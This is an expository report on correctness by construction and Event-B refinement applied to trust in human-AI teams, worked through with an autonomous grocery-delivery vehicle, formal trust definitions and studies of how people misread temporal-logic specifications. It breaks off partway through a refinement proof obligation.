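# Correctness by Construction in Human-AI Teams: What Refinement Proofs Can Guarantee About Trustworthy Autonomy

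## What correctness by construction means and why it is proposed for human-AI teams

Correctness by construction is a way of developing a program, or a larger system, together with the proof that it meets its specification. The developer starts from a precise statement of what the result must do and works towards it in small steps, proving at each step that the new version still meets the requirements of the previous one. The usual alternative, post-hoc verification, tries to prove that a finished program meets its specification. Both belong to formal methods, the part of computer science that describes systems mathematically and proves properties of those descriptions.

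Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah (2023), two computer scientists at the University of Southampton, have proposed the approach for teams in which people rely on autonomous machines. In *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B*, they write that it "allows to deduce guarantees about trustworthy autonomy in human-AI partnerships". To judge that claim, readers need some idea of what the proofs prove.

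### A program derived from its postcondition

A program of three lines is enough to show the difference between the two approaches. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, wanted a program that sets a variable m to the larger of two fixed numbers x and y. He began with the *postcondition*, the statement that must be true when the program ends:

```
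R:  (m = x or m = y) and m ≥ x and m ≥ y
```

The obvious way to make the bracket true is the assignment m := x. Replacing m by x throughout R shows when this assignment makes the rest true as well. The result is (x = x or x = y) and x ≥ x and x ≥ y, which simplifies to x ≥ y. Dijkstra called this condition the *weakest precondition* of the assignment, the least that must be true beforehand to guarantee R afterwards. He then wrote it into the program as a *guard*, a test that must pass before the assignment may run.

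With this one guarded assignment the program never gives a wrong answer, but it aborts whenever x is smaller than y, because then no guard is true. So another assignment is needed. The same substitution for m := y gives the guard y ≥ x, and the program becomes:

```
if x ≥ y → m := x
 ▯ y ≥ x → m := y
fi
```

For every pair of numbers at least one guard is now true, and the job is done. (If x equals y, both are true and the machine may take either branch. Dijkstra admitted that he had to overcome "considerable mental resistance" before he took programs with such open choices seriously. Event-B, the method used in the 2023 proposal, is full of them.)

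Suppose a programmer instead writes m := x on its own and tries to prove it correct afterwards. The proof gets stuck on x ≥ y, the same formula that was a line of the program in the derivation, and the programmer has to go back to the code. *Flexible Correct-by-Construction Programming* (Runge, Bordis and colleagues, 2022) describes post-hoc verification as often a matter of trial and error, because people write the program without the proof in mind and its structure then makes the proof tedious.

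Runge and colleagues also describe the modern, rule-based form of the approach. The developer starts from a *Hoare triple* {P} S {Q}, which means that if P is true and S runs, then S terminates and Q is true. At the start, S is a hole. Each rule fills a hole with one programming construct and has a side condition that must be proved. The maximum program takes three rule applications. The selection rule creates two branches, provided that their guards together cover every case P allows. The assignment rule then fills each branch, provided that the branch's guard implies R with the new value substituted in. When no holes remain, the program is correct because each step was proved correct.

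Correctness by construction restricts developers, who can add only one construct at a time, must stay within the rules, and in practice need special tools. Runge and colleagues report that others have argued it produces better programs and reduces verification effort, which is weaker evidence than a measurement. The derivation is not automatic either. Dijkstra called his rules a calculus rather than an algorithm. Deriving a branching program like the one above is fairly routine, but a loop needs what he called "invention", because somebody has to think of a statement that stays true on every pass and a quantity that keeps shrinking.

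### From guarded commands to Event-B

Some years earlier, in *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness* (1968), Dijkstra had asked how to derive an algorithm from its specification, while others were asking how to prove that a given algorithm meets a given specification. He reasoned that somebody usually has to write the algorithm anyway. His example was a buffer to which one process adds portions of information and from which another process, the consumer, removes them. Let n be the number of portions in the buffer. The buffer can't hold fewer than zero portions, so the requirement is n ≥ 0. Adding a portion can't violate this. Removing one reduces n by 1, which keeps n ≥ 0 only if n was at least 1, so the consumer has to wait until n ≥ 1. The rest of the design follows from that condition, though Dijkstra conceded that some early readers thought his final version came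 out of a magician's box.

*Correct by construction* (2018), a historical sketch, recounts that the alternative at the time, Hoare's method, was the only way to verify structured programs, and that people found it hard to use in practice.

Niklaus Wirth named stepwise refinement in *Program Development by Stepwise Refinement* (Wirth, 1978; first published in 1971), which treated programming as a sequence of design decisions that split tasks into subtasks and data into data structures. The refinement calculus, which Ralph-Johan Back began in his 1978 doctoral thesis and Carroll Morgan developed in the textbook *Programming from Specifications*, defines mathematically when such a step is correct. It treats a specification as a program, even if no computer can run it. A step from one program to the next is a *refinement* if the new program keeps every guarantee of the old one.

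Jean-Raymond Abrial built a full development method on the idea. *Foundations of the B Method* describes refinement as the key notion of his B method, which covers the specification, design and coding of software. Abrial later developed Event-B from B. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of his book on Event-B, Abrial (2013) places modelling and proof before any coding, so that the eventual system "will be correct by construction". He does not claim that its concepts are new, and he lists the older formalisms they come from. Event-B's scope matters for human-AI teams because a model usually includes the software's surroundings as well as the software, so it can represent traffic, signals and people.

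In this report, "correctness by construction" always means development by refinement, but the phrase has other uses. Acikmese (2015) describes a "correct-by-construction" project on autonomous driving in which software tools generate the control code from a specification in temporal logic, a logic for statements about what happens over time. Nobody proves a chain of intermediate versions in that approach. Runge and colleagues mention another approach with nearly the same name, a software process that uses formal modelling and analysis at several stages to catch defects early.

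### The notation, with a customer and a vehicle

Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah use an autonomous delivery vehicle as their running example, and the rest of this report uses a slightly fuller version of it. A customer wants five kilograms of groceries brought from a shop and has to decide whether to send a vehicle with a limited battery.

An Event-B model has two kinds of parts, as Hoang, in *An Introduction to the Event-B Modelling Method*, explains. *Contexts* hold whatever stays fixed: sets, constants, and axioms about them. *Machines* hold whatever changes. A very small model of the vehicle, reduced to its battery, could look like this:

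```
CONTEXT   battery
CONSTANTS capacity, cost
AXIOMS    capacity and cost are whole numbers
          1 ≤ cost ≤ capacity

MACHINE   vehicle    (sees battery)
VARIABLE  charge
INVARIANT 0 ≤ charge ≤ capacity
EVENTS
  initialisation:  charge := capacity
  deliver:   when charge ≥ cost  then charge := charge − cost
  recharge:  charge := capacity
```

The *variable* charge is the state of the machine. An *event* is one possible change of that state, and its *guard*, the part after "when", is the condition under which the event may happen. Recharging has no guard, so it may happen at any time. The *invariant* is a statement that must be true in every state the machine can reach. The modeller has to prove that it holds at the start and that each event preserves it. Each formula to be proved is called a *proof obligation*.

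For delivery, the obligation is to prove that if charge ≥ cost before the trip, then charge − cost ≥ 0 after it. This has the same form as Dijkstra's buffer problem, and the modeller can find the guard the same way Dijkstra did, by starting from the requirement that the charge must not fall below zero and using the amount a delivery subtracts to work out what must be true beforehand.

In the machines Abrial's *Introduction* describes, events take no time and no two happen at once. If several guards are true, one of their events happens, but the model doesn't specify which. If no guard is true, the machine has deadlocked. A guard therefore only permits its event, so a vehicle that recharges over and over and never delivers anything is still behaving as this machine allows.

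Refinement would replace the machine with a more detailed one, for instance with separate figures for the way out and the way back, and the modeller would prove that the detailed machine does nothing that the first one forbids. Hoang says broadly that properties proved at the abstract level remain true in later refinements. *pyeb* (2025), which presents a Python implementation of Event-B, states more narrowly that all the machines satisfy the *safety* properties of the most abstract one, meaning properties of the form "something bad never happens". The narrower claim is the one to rely on, and it covers "the battery never runs below zero" but not "the groceries arrive".

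### The "if" in every guarantee

The proof about the vehicle shows only that if a delivery never uses more than the stated amount of energy, the variable matches the battery's actual charge, and nothing else drains the battery, then the battery never runs below zero. Hoang writes proof obligations in the form H ⊢ G, meaning that the goal G holds under the hypotheses H. These hypotheses include the axioms, which he describes as "presumed properties".

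Suppose the proof assumes that a trip uses 30 units, but cold weather raises the real consumption to 40. A vehicle that sets out with 35 units satisfies the guard but runs out on the road. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about consumption is false.

A proof within a model relies on assumptions that it doesn't establish. Whoever receives a formal guarantee therefore still has to show, through measurement and testing, that the assumptions hold for the particular vehicle on the day it is used. Some of these assumptions can be about people. One of Abrial's larger examples is a train control system whose model includes the track equipment and the drivers. He sets out to prove that trains move safely if they obey the signals, so a driver who passes a red signal violates an assumption of the proof but doesn't refute it.

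A specification's postcondition needs checking as much as its precondition. Removing "m = x or m = y" from Dijkstra's postcondition makes the assignment m := |x| + |y| correct by construction, even though it does not generally give the maximum. Abrial found a similar omission in a huge requirements document for an aircraft alarm system, which nowhere required the system not to give false alarms. When he asked about it, he was told that "of course everybody knows" that. A team could have developed a system from that document without a single faulty step and ended up with an alarm that went off all day. Abrial's earlier tutorial in *Formal Methods* makes correctness by construction depend on the "crucial relationship between requirements and formal model". People have to judge that relationship because the requirements are in ordinary language.

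The proofs also apply only to a model of the vehicle. Unless the developers refine that model all the way down to code, someone must separately show that the onboard software does what the model's delivery event does.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* (Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) defines trust in a system as the belief or attitude that it is helpful and beneficial in achieving the user's goal, particularly in uncertain situations. Trust in this sense describes the customer's state of mind, so it can be high because the vehicle has a friendly voice, or low because of something she read about a different vehicle.

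Trustworthiness is a property of the vehicle and means that it deserves that attitude. For traditional machines, Mousavi and colleagues write, trustworthiness often comes down to reliability. A machine that makes its own decisions must also make them for the user's benefit, which they call *beneficiality*. Their example of reliability without beneficiality is the robot in *The Terminator*, which people would prefer to be less reliable. A more ordinary example is a delivery vehicle that always arrives on time but collects goods from whichever shop pays its operator a commission. The battery invariant above concerns the vehicle's reliability and doesn't constrain its choice of shop.

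Appropriate reliance means that what a person does matches what the system will do. The customer relies on the vehicle appropriately if she sends it when it will deliver and makes other arrangements when it won't. She can get this wrong by sending it with 20 units of charge on a trip that needs 30, or by driving to the shop herself when a fully charged vehicle is available. A proof that she never sees prevents neither mistake. The owner of a poor vehicle with an accurate battery gauge might still rely on it appropriately, because she can tell when not to send it.

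These notions are easy to confuse. Mousavi and colleagues expect that people are more likely to trust a robot if someone can prove that it works reliably and for their benefit. That may be true, but it is a claim about people, and they support it with general experience of software verification, not a study of users. A refinement proof can directly support only the part of trustworthiness that somebody has written into the model.

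### Why the vehicle's record is not enough

Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah start from the customer's question of whether the vehicle can make a particular delivery. They argue that checks during design can establish basic safety and general reliability, but can't answer this question because it depends on the vehicle's current battery level and payload and on what the user requires. Past performance can't answer it either, since a vehicle that completed all its earlier deliveries may still have too little charge for this one. Research on trust between agents has historically relied on past behaviour, so they propose to complement it with what they call *actual trust*, which is based on what an agent can do and is committed to do now.

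This kind of trust depends on the task. A vehicle that is fit to carry five kilograms of groceries may not be fit to pick up a passenger. Trust also requires more than ability, because a fully charged vehicle near the customer may already be committed to someone else.

An Event-B proof is also design-time work, but it can help with today's battery because the statement it proves is conditional. The modeller proves the statement about the guard once, for every possible value of the charge, and a gauge reading before each trip then shows whether the condition holds that day. The proof takes far more work than the check but does not have to be repeated, and neither is much use to the customer without the other.

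This seems the strongest reading of the proposal, but it goes beyond what the 2023 paper demonstrates. Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah call their work an initial step. Their model starts with the vehicle's ability, and refinements add the customer's knowledge and then the vehicle's commitment. No check runs on a vehicle, and the part of the model they print has no variable for the battery. They argue that a model built up gradually by refinement is easier to understand and to prove than a single complex one, and that the abstract levels let a modeller postpone whatever is still unclear about trust.

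Other researchers on correctness by construction are less sure that design time is the right place for guarantees about AI. Ter Beek, Cleophas and colleagues (2025) write in *X-by-Construction Meets AI* that components that learn from data make it "difficult—if not impossible" to ensure correctness at design time, which is one reason they want to combine construction with monitoring of the running system. This is not an obstacle for battery arithmetic, but a real vehicle probably also has a component that learned to recognise pedestrians from examples. Nobody derived that component from a postcondition, and the easiest way to include it in the proof is to add another assumption.

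## Writing trust down as a property that can be proved

"The customer can trust the vehicle" is a reasonable aim but too vague to prove. It doesn't specify the task, what the customer has to know about the vehicle, or whether a vehicle counts as trustworthy if it can do the task but plans to do something else. Anyone writing the aim as a formula has to decide all three, and every choice leaves something out.

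For Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah, an agent i (the *trustor*) trusts an agent or group j (the *trustee*) with a task t only if i can verify that j is able to deliver t and is committed to doing so.

### Ability, knowledge and commitment

The bottom layer of their Event-B model covers only ability, meaning that the vehicle must have an action, or a sequence of actions, that ensures the delivery. The model represents ability as a table that pairs groups of trustees with tasks. The modeller enters "this vehicle, five kilograms of groceries" by hand, and the model does not derive the entry from the battery. Tasks are also only names, so if the customer needs the groceries by six o'clock, the modeller has to add another task, such as "five kilograms by six", which the model does not connect to the first.

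At this level, Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah assume that agents cooperate, share their information and know their own and each other's abilities perfectly. The knowledge layer adds a list of who is fully aware of whose abilities. The customer uses the company's app, so the list pairs her with the vehicle. Her neighbour has never heard of the company, so he isn't on the list and doesn't trust the vehicle in this sense, even though it could deliver to him just as well. Awareness is all or nothing here, so the list can't represent a customer who knows how much the vehicle can carry but not how much charge it has.

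The commitment layer adds a yes-or-no value for each combination of trustor, trustee and task. The customer would like to know whether the vehicle *intends* to deliver. As a stand-in for intentions, Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah use publicly announced commitments, which everybody can see and a program can record. They argue that full access to agents' intentions would conflict with privacy and with encapsulation, the design principle that a component's inner workings stay hidden from other components. Finding out what an AI system intends also remains an open problem (Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2024, *Formal Specification of Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems*).

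But the operator can make announcements carelessly. Suppose it accepts the same grocery job from five customers for a vehicle with enough charge for one trip. The vehicle can do the job, each customer knows this, and the commitment value is "yes" for all five. Every customer's trust meets the definition, because the definition applies to each customer separately, but four of them get no groceries.

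### A formula for actual trust

Akintunde and colleagues, who include both authors of the 2023 paper, replace the hand-filled tables with a model from which a program can work out ability and knowledge. The model is an *interpreted system*. Each agent in it has

- a set of private *local states*, which hold everything the agent has to go on,
- a set of *actions*,
- a *protocol*, which lists the actions it may take in each local state, and
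- a rule for how its local state changes, given what everybody does.

The environment is an extra agent with the same components, so it can represent traffic or weather. A *global state* consists of one local state for each agent, including the environment.

Knowledge then has an exact definition. The customer can't tell two global states apart if her own local state is the same in both, and she knows a statement if it is true in every global state that she can't tell apart from the actual one. For ability, Akintunde and colleagues use alternating-time temporal logic, a logic for what groups of agents can achieve. A group is able to bring about φ in the next step if its members have a joint action after which φ is true whatever everyone else does. Put together, and with the symbols spelled out, the definition is:

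```
T_i(Γ, φ), "agent i trusts group Γ to bring about φ",
is true in state q if, for every state q' that i cannot tell apart from q:

   Γ has a joint action in q' such that φ is true in the next state,
   whatever the other agents do,

   and φ fits the declared intentions of the members of Γ.
```

To see it at work, treat a whole delivery as one step that needs 30 units of charge, and suppose the vehicle has either 50 units or 20. It has announced that it will deliver. If the customer's app displays only a photograph of the vehicle, her local state is the same in both cases. Even when the charge is really 50, she can't rule out 20, and at 20 the vehicle has no action that gets the groceries to her. The formula is false. If the app displays the charge, the formula becomes true at 50 and stays false at 20. Nobody has changed the vehicle, only what the customer can see. (A light that simply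 turned green at 30 units would do just as well, since she only needs to tell the states where the vehicle can deliver from the states where it can't.)

The 2023 paper's assumption of shared, perfect knowledge of abilities therefore no longer holds. Intentions are still public. Each agent has a declared list of goals that the others know, and this list is the same in every state of the system, so a vehicle in this model can't change its goals.

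The formula also differs from the everyday word "trust". It is true only when the customer would be right to rely on the vehicle, whatever her actual attitude. The definition checks every state she can't tell apart from the actual one, including the actual state itself, so whenever the formula is true, the vehicle can deliver. A customer who confidently sends out a vehicle with an empty battery therefore doesn't trust it in this sense.

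### Trying the formula on small cases

Suppose the shop hands out orders at either the front or the back door today, and the vehicle doesn't know which. In each case some action works, so the formula is true, even though the vehicle would have to guess. Akintunde and colleagues acknowledge that they use the weaker, *de dicto* notion of knowledge, in which an agent knows that a strategy exists but not which one. This is harmless for the customer, who isn't driving, but the vehicle needs to know which strategy works. Their informal description of trust does require the trustee to have "epistemic capacity", but the formula has no term for it.

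The condition on intentions is also less settled than it looks. It compares φ with the goals that all members of the group share and keeps the overlap, which is either φ itself or nothing. In the full paper, this overlap must be "nonempty and consistent". In a three-page version for another conference, Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2024), in *Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems*, ask only that it be consistent, and an empty set is always consistent because it contains nothing to contradict. Both versions then explain the condition in words as φ being consistent with each agent's intentions, which is a third condition. For a single vehicle, the differences are:

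| What the vehicle has announced | Overlap is "consistent" | Overlap is "nonempty and consistent" | Explanation in words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It will deliver the groceries | counts as willing | counts as willing | counts as willing |
| Nothing about groceries | counts as willing | does not count | counts as willing |
| It will not deliver them | counts as willing | does not count | does not count |

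Read literally, the short version admits a vehicle that has announced its refusal. That is surely unintended, so the full version's wording is the one to use. The full version also fits Akintunde and colleagues' proof that trusting a group does not imply trusting a larger group that contains it. In their proof, two agents intend the outcome and a third intends the opposite, so the three together fail the test. A test of ability alone would never give this result, because a larger group can always do what the smaller group could.

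The worked example in Akintunde and colleagues' paper has a similar problem. A sender wants to transmit one bit over a faulty channel, and the receiver should send back an acknowledgement. They conclude that, before anything has arrived, the sender trusts the receiver to bring about the acknowledgement. They reason that the sender only has to consider the state in which the receiver already has the bit. But the sender's local state is the same whether or not the bit has arrived, so it has to consider the starting state too. In the usual version of the problem, the receiver has nothing to acknowledge in the starting state and can't produce an acknowledgement in one step, so the definition as printed makes the formula false.

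This small slip in a toy example exposes two restrictions that matter for real deliveries. First, the formula covers only one step, whereas a delivery involves driving, loading and driving back. (The 2023 definition allows a sequence of actions, at least in words, and Akintunde and colleagues list multistep strategies as future work.) Second, the formula must hold "whatever the other agents do", and the environment is one of those agents. If the model allows traffic to block the road completely, no amount of charge makes the vehicle trusted. The modeller either accepts a formula that is never true or adds an assumption that the road is never fully blocked.

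Akintunde and colleagues suggest checking the formula on a given model with MCMAS, an existing automatic verifier for multiagent systems, but they have not yet run the evaluation. By analogy with a closely related logic, they classify the problem as Δ₂ᵖ-complete. Δ₂ᵖ is the class of problems that a program could solve in polynomial time if it could call a solver for NP problems. This classification probably overstates the difficulty here, because a program has only one step to check and can go through the indistinguishable states, the joint actions and their results one by one. The size of the model is a bigger problem, because ten vehicles with a hundred charge levels each already have 10²⁰ combinations of charge.

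### Other ways to write trust down

Most customers would rely on a vehicle that gets through traffic 98 times out of 100, but the formula can't express that. Akintunde and colleagues describe a logic, published by Xiaowei Huang and Marta Kwiatkowska in 2017, that can. Its agents see only part of the state and can change their minds as well as act, and some transitions are random. It expresses trust in degrees, with separate operators for competence and disposition. *Competence trust* is the probability the customer gives to the vehicle being capable of the task, meaning that at least one intention open to it would lead it to carry the task out. *Disposition trust* is the probability she gives to the vehicle being willing, meaning that it would carry the task out under every intention it might have. A fully charged vehicle that is free to take a better-paid job could score high on the first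 and low on the second. This logic is the better tool for someone who has to decide how much risk to accept, but no algorithm can check every formula of the full logic, although restricted parts of it are decidable.

An obvious source for those probabilities is the vehicle's record. Reputation-based trust, which Akintunde and colleagues illustrate with a 2004 model by Ramchurn and others, rests on the expectation that agents that have performed well will continue to do so. The record doesn't show today's charge, but it does reflect things nobody thought to model, such as a gauge that sticks in winter or an operator who accepts jobs and quietly drops them. Customers can also use it without a model of the vehicle, which almost none of them have. Akintunde and colleagues accept that a record can narrow down the candidates and that an intelligent agent could use both kinds of trust. However,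 they argue that verifying current abilities is less biased than relying on the past. They may well be right, but they offer no data comparing the two.

The cognitive account of Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone starts from the trustor's mental state. To trust the vehicle, the customer must have some idea of what it wants and what it will do, and must believe that this fits her own plans. *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021) lists three of the beliefs involved, which concern the trustee's willingness, its competence and the trustor's dependence on it. Actual trust has no counterpart to dependence, so its formula can be true even for a customer who already has enough food. The cognitive account therefore better explains why a person relies on one vehicle and ignores another that is equally capable. It is much harder to verify, however,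 because a verifier would first have to establish what both sides believe and intend.

Centeio Jorge and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, offer a definition of their own, in which trust is a belief about trustworthiness:

```
T(x, y) = B_x(TW_y(x))
```

Here TW_y(x) is how trustworthy y is towards x, and B_x is what x believes. Trust is *appropriate* when x's belief about y's trustworthiness is accurate. The customer over-trusts the vehicle if she believes it is more trustworthy than it is, and under-trusts it if she believes it is less trustworthy. The 2024 formula can't express over-trust because it requires knowledge, and nobody can know something false. The Delft definition is therefore the natural choice for judging whether a person's opinion of a machine is accurate.

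Trust also works in the other direction, from machine to human. Centeio Jorge and colleagues use the example of a car that gives its driver instructions and takes over when it recognises danger. To decide when to take over, the car has to estimate whether the driver will follow an instruction, which depends partly on whether the driver trusts the car. The car therefore needs a belief about the driver's belief about the car. The researchers propose to estimate the driver's trustworthiness as a weighted sum of ability, benevolence and integrity, but don't say how to choose the weights. They also leave aside how agents form such beliefs, have no settled measure of when a belief "matches", and have not yet tested the definitions on users.

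Actual trust is the easiest of these notions to put into a refinement proof, because a modeller can define each of its components as a state, an action or a public record. That is a reason to start with it, although customers may have a different notion of trust in mind.

### Whether people can tell what a formula means

Somebody still has to read the formula and judge whether it matches what people wanted, and formal-methods researchers often assume that readers can do this. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) reviewed 25 papers claiming that temporal logic specifications are interpretable to humans, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

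Even trained people find it hard to write formulas. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied the mistakes people make with linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes a sequence of states with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". They started the project after two of them heard a roboticist make a mistake in a short introduction to LTL that neither he nor the rest of the audience noticed. They first collected typical errors from 90 students in a course, then tested 57 students from a later run of that course, 29 researchers with some LTL experience, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

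| Share of wrong answers | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, aloud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English into LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| LTL into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

The most common mistake in writing was to leave out an "always". For the delivery vehicle it would look like this:

```
intended:  always (sent → eventually arrived)
written:   sent → eventually arrived
```

The lower formula concerns only the first moment of the run. If the customer sends nothing at that moment, the formula is true whatever happens for the rest of the day. When reading formulas, half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 missed that "reserved until arrived" in LTL guarantees that the groceries arrive at some point. Some of the wrong answers in the larger student group were reasonable readings of ambiguous English. Each researcher wrote only two formulas, so their 28% is a rough figure.

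Siu and colleagues tested a task that a customer or safety officer would face: deciding whether a specification is good enough. Their 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, saw positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each position came with a specification in signal temporal logic, which adds numbers and time intervals to operators like those of LTL. The participants decided whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game and, if not, whether it allowed a losing plan or no plan at all. Each person judged 30 cases, presented as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees.

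On average they got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. People preferred the English text, but the format did not significantly affect accuracy. Those familiar with formal methods did slightly better. They were also highly confident, and no less confident when their answers were wrong.

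Participants tended to err in the dangerous direction. They were right more often than not about valid specifications, but mostly wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped checking once they found one winning plan. Someone who checked a trust formula that way would approve it after thinking of one case in which the groceries arrive. Siu and colleagues warn that the figures don't measure real-world validation, since the task was new to everyone and mistakes had almost no consequences for the participants. On the other hand, the specifications had at most 49 symbols, and most mobile robots need longer ones.

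The nearest evidence concerns Z, an older notation than Event-B that is also based on set theory. Siu and colleagues recount studies by Vinter and others in which computer scientists trained in Z often fell back on habits from everyday language, especially when the formulas referred to real things. In another study, by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, students on a specification course interpreted symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% and incomplete operations 63%.

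Training has not helped much so far. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested active learning, a standard teaching method. Average accuracy was 65%, higher than the earlier 45%, but they found no significant difference between people who learned actively, people who also received feedback and people who did neither.

A more promising idea is to let people write requirements without formulas. With NASA's requirements tool FRET, developers write restricted English such as "Rover shall always satisfy battery > 0", and the tool translates it into temporal logic. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) describes four case studies that used it. For an aircraft engine controller, 14 requirements in ordinary English grew into 42, partly through discussing them with experts and partly through examining the test cases. FRET can't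 translate into Event-B, so a modeller still has to do that by hand.

In *Automating Requirements Formalization*, Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) use a language model to draft several candidate versions of a requirement in restricted English. Their program then shows the user example runs to accept or reject. Suppose the candidates are "upon a request, deliver", which applies only to the first request, and "whenever there is a request, deliver". A run in which the customer asks twice and gets one delivery distinguishes the two, and the user can judge it without knowing any logic. The program picks runs that eliminate about half of the remaining candidates, so a thousand candidates take around ten answers. An earlier method that compares candidates in pairs could need up to 999. On requirements with more than ten candidates, Mendoza and colleagues report 2.5 times less manual effort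 on average than with earlier tools. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a related method. The user labels runs and, where possible, answers questions in plain language, while the program searches through up to millions of formulas.

These methods can only raise points on which the candidates differ. If every candidate omits something, as the aircraft alarm requirements omitted false alarms, no example run will reveal the omission. A single run also doesn't show whether the trust formula is true. It shows that the groceries arrived, but not whether the vehicle could have delivered them in worse traffic, or what else the customer thought possible when she sent it. She would have to judge whole situations instead, such as one in which the vehicle has 50 units, her app displays the charge, and the operator has announced nothing about groceries.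 If she says she wouldn't call this trust, the modeller needs the "nonempty" condition.

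## Building a team model by refinement and deducing its properties

The trust formula applies to one situation at a time, but a proof about the delivery vehicle also has to cover what happens when the vehicle drives off, recharges or takes another job. In Event-B, the modeller writes these changes as events and proves that none of them leads to a state in which the customer trusts a vehicle that can't do the task.

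The only event that Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah print adds a trusted triple of trustor, trustees and task. A vehicle loses abilities during the day, so a fuller model also needs events that remove them. This model can leave out the battery at first and add it later by refinement.

### Trust backed by ability

The most abstract machine records which vehicles are able to do which tasks, and who trusts which vehicle with which task.

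```
SETS       PERSON, VEHICLE, TASK
VARIABLES  able      a set of pairs (vehicle, task)
           trusted   a set of triples (person, vehicle, task)

INVARIANT  backed:   if (p, v, t) ∈ trusted then (v, t) ∈ able

EVENTS
  initialisation:  able := any set of pairs,  trusted := ∅
  trust:  any p, v, t  when (v, t) ∈ able
          then trusted := trusted ∪ {(p, v, t)}
  gain:   any G  then able := able ∪ G
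  lose:   any L  when L ⊆ able
          then able := able \ L
```

The letters after "any" are *parameters*, which can take any values that satisfy the guard. G and L are sets of pairs because one recharge or one drive can affect several tasks at once. The backslash removes the members of L from able.

The invariant *backed* is the trust property: nobody trusts a vehicle with a task it can't do. The *initialisation* obligation is to prove that the machine starts in a state where this is true. Here nobody trusts anything at the start, so it is true whatever the vehicles can do. (Some invariants are harder to start with. Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah have one which, in its refined form, says that every trustor already trusts some group with every task. A machine that started with an empty list of trust would fail the initialisation obligation for it.)

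The other obligation is *invariant preservation*, and the modeller has to prove it for each event:

```
I(a),  guard(x, a),  step(x, a, a')   ⊢   I(a')
```

Here a is the state before the event, a' the state after it, x the parameters and I the invariant. In words, if the invariant and the guard are true and the event happens, then the invariant is still true. The event *trust* passes because its guard checks the new triple, and *gain* passes because it only enlarges the set of abilities. For *lose*, the obligation is:

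```
every (p, v, t) ∈ trusted has (v, t) ∈ able
L ⊆ able
⊢
every (p, v, t) ∈ trusted has (v, t) ∈ able \ L
```

Nobody can prove this, because it is false in a state that the machine reaches after a single *trust* event:

```
before:      able    = {(vehicle, groceries)}
             trusted = {(customer, vehicle, groceries)}
parameter:   L       = {(vehicle, groceries)}
after:       able    = ∅
             trusted = {(customer, vehicle, groceries)}
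```

The vehicle has lost its only ability and the customer still trusts it. The repair is to make the event withdraw trust as well:

```
  lose:   any L  when L ⊆ able
          then able    := able \ L
               trusted := trusted without every (p, v, t) that has (v, t) ∈ L
```

Any triple that remains in trusted was there before the event, so its pair was in able. Its pair is not in L, because otherwise the event would have removed the triple. So its pair is in able \ L, and the obligation holds.

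Abrial, Butler and colleagues (2009) work through a similar failure in *Rodin*, a paper on the software tool for Event-B. Their model tracks who is inside a building and who is outside, with the invariant that nobody is both. Their first version of the event for entering adds the person to those inside but does not remove her from those outside. The proof obligation fails, and they note that either the invariant or the event must be wrong. They decide the event is wrong and add the missing action.

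A failed proof doesn't settle which repair is right, though. The modeller could also have saved *backed* by giving *lose* a stronger guard, so that a vehicle can only lose abilities nobody is relying on. That obligation is just as easy to prove. But it describes a battery that can't run down while a customer is counting on it, and at this stage nothing in the vehicle would make that true. (Programs now make such repairs too. *Event-B Agent* (2026) describes one, built on a language model, that strengthens guards and invariants until the proofs go through.)

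### First refinement: a battery

The abstract machine doesn't specify what makes a vehicle able to do a task. The first refinement replaces *able* with a charge level for each vehicle and the charge required for each task.

```
CONSTANTS  capacity, and cost(t) for each task,  with 1 ≤ cost(t) ≤ capacity
VARIABLES  trusted, and charge(v) for each vehicle

INVARIANTS range:  0 ≤ charge(v) ≤ capacity
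           glue:   (v, t) ∈ able  exactly when  cost(t) ≤ charge(v)

EVENTS
  initialisation:  charge(v) := capacity for every v,  trusted := ∅

  trust     refines trust:  any p, v, t  when cost(t) ≤ charge(v)
                            then trusted := trusted ∪ {(p, v, t)}

  recharge  refines gain:   any v
                            then charge(v) := any value from charge(v) to capacity

  drive     refines lose:   any v, d  when 1 ≤ d ≤ charge(v)
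                            then charge(v) := charge(v) − d
                                 trusted := trusted without every (p, v, t)

that has cost(t) > charge(v) − d
```

An event's assignments all happen at once, so charge(v) on the right-hand side always means the charge before the drive. *Glue* is the *gluing invariant*, which links the variables of the two machines. The events no longer use the variable *able*, but the gluing invariant still defines what its value would have been.

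Suppose the capacity is 100 units and the vehicle has 62 left. A grocery run costs 40 and a pharmacy run costs 55, and the customer trusts the vehicle with both.

| Event | Charge afterwards | Trusted tasks | Matching L in the abstract event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | 62 | groceries, pharmacy | |
| drive 10 | 52 | groceries | {(vehicle, pharmacy)} |
| drive 15 | 37 | none | {(vehicle, groceries)} |

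In the model, trust ends as soon as the charge becomes too low. It does not include the customer's display, which might still read 62, so we cannot deduce from the model whether she finds out.

The modeller now has to prove that the battery machine does nothing the abstract machine forbids. Hoang (2012), in *Proof Hints for Event-B*, writes this as a single obligation. With a for the abstract state, c for the detailed state and J for the gluing invariant, it is:

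```
I(a),  J(a, c),  guard_c(y, c),  step_c(y, c, c')
⊢
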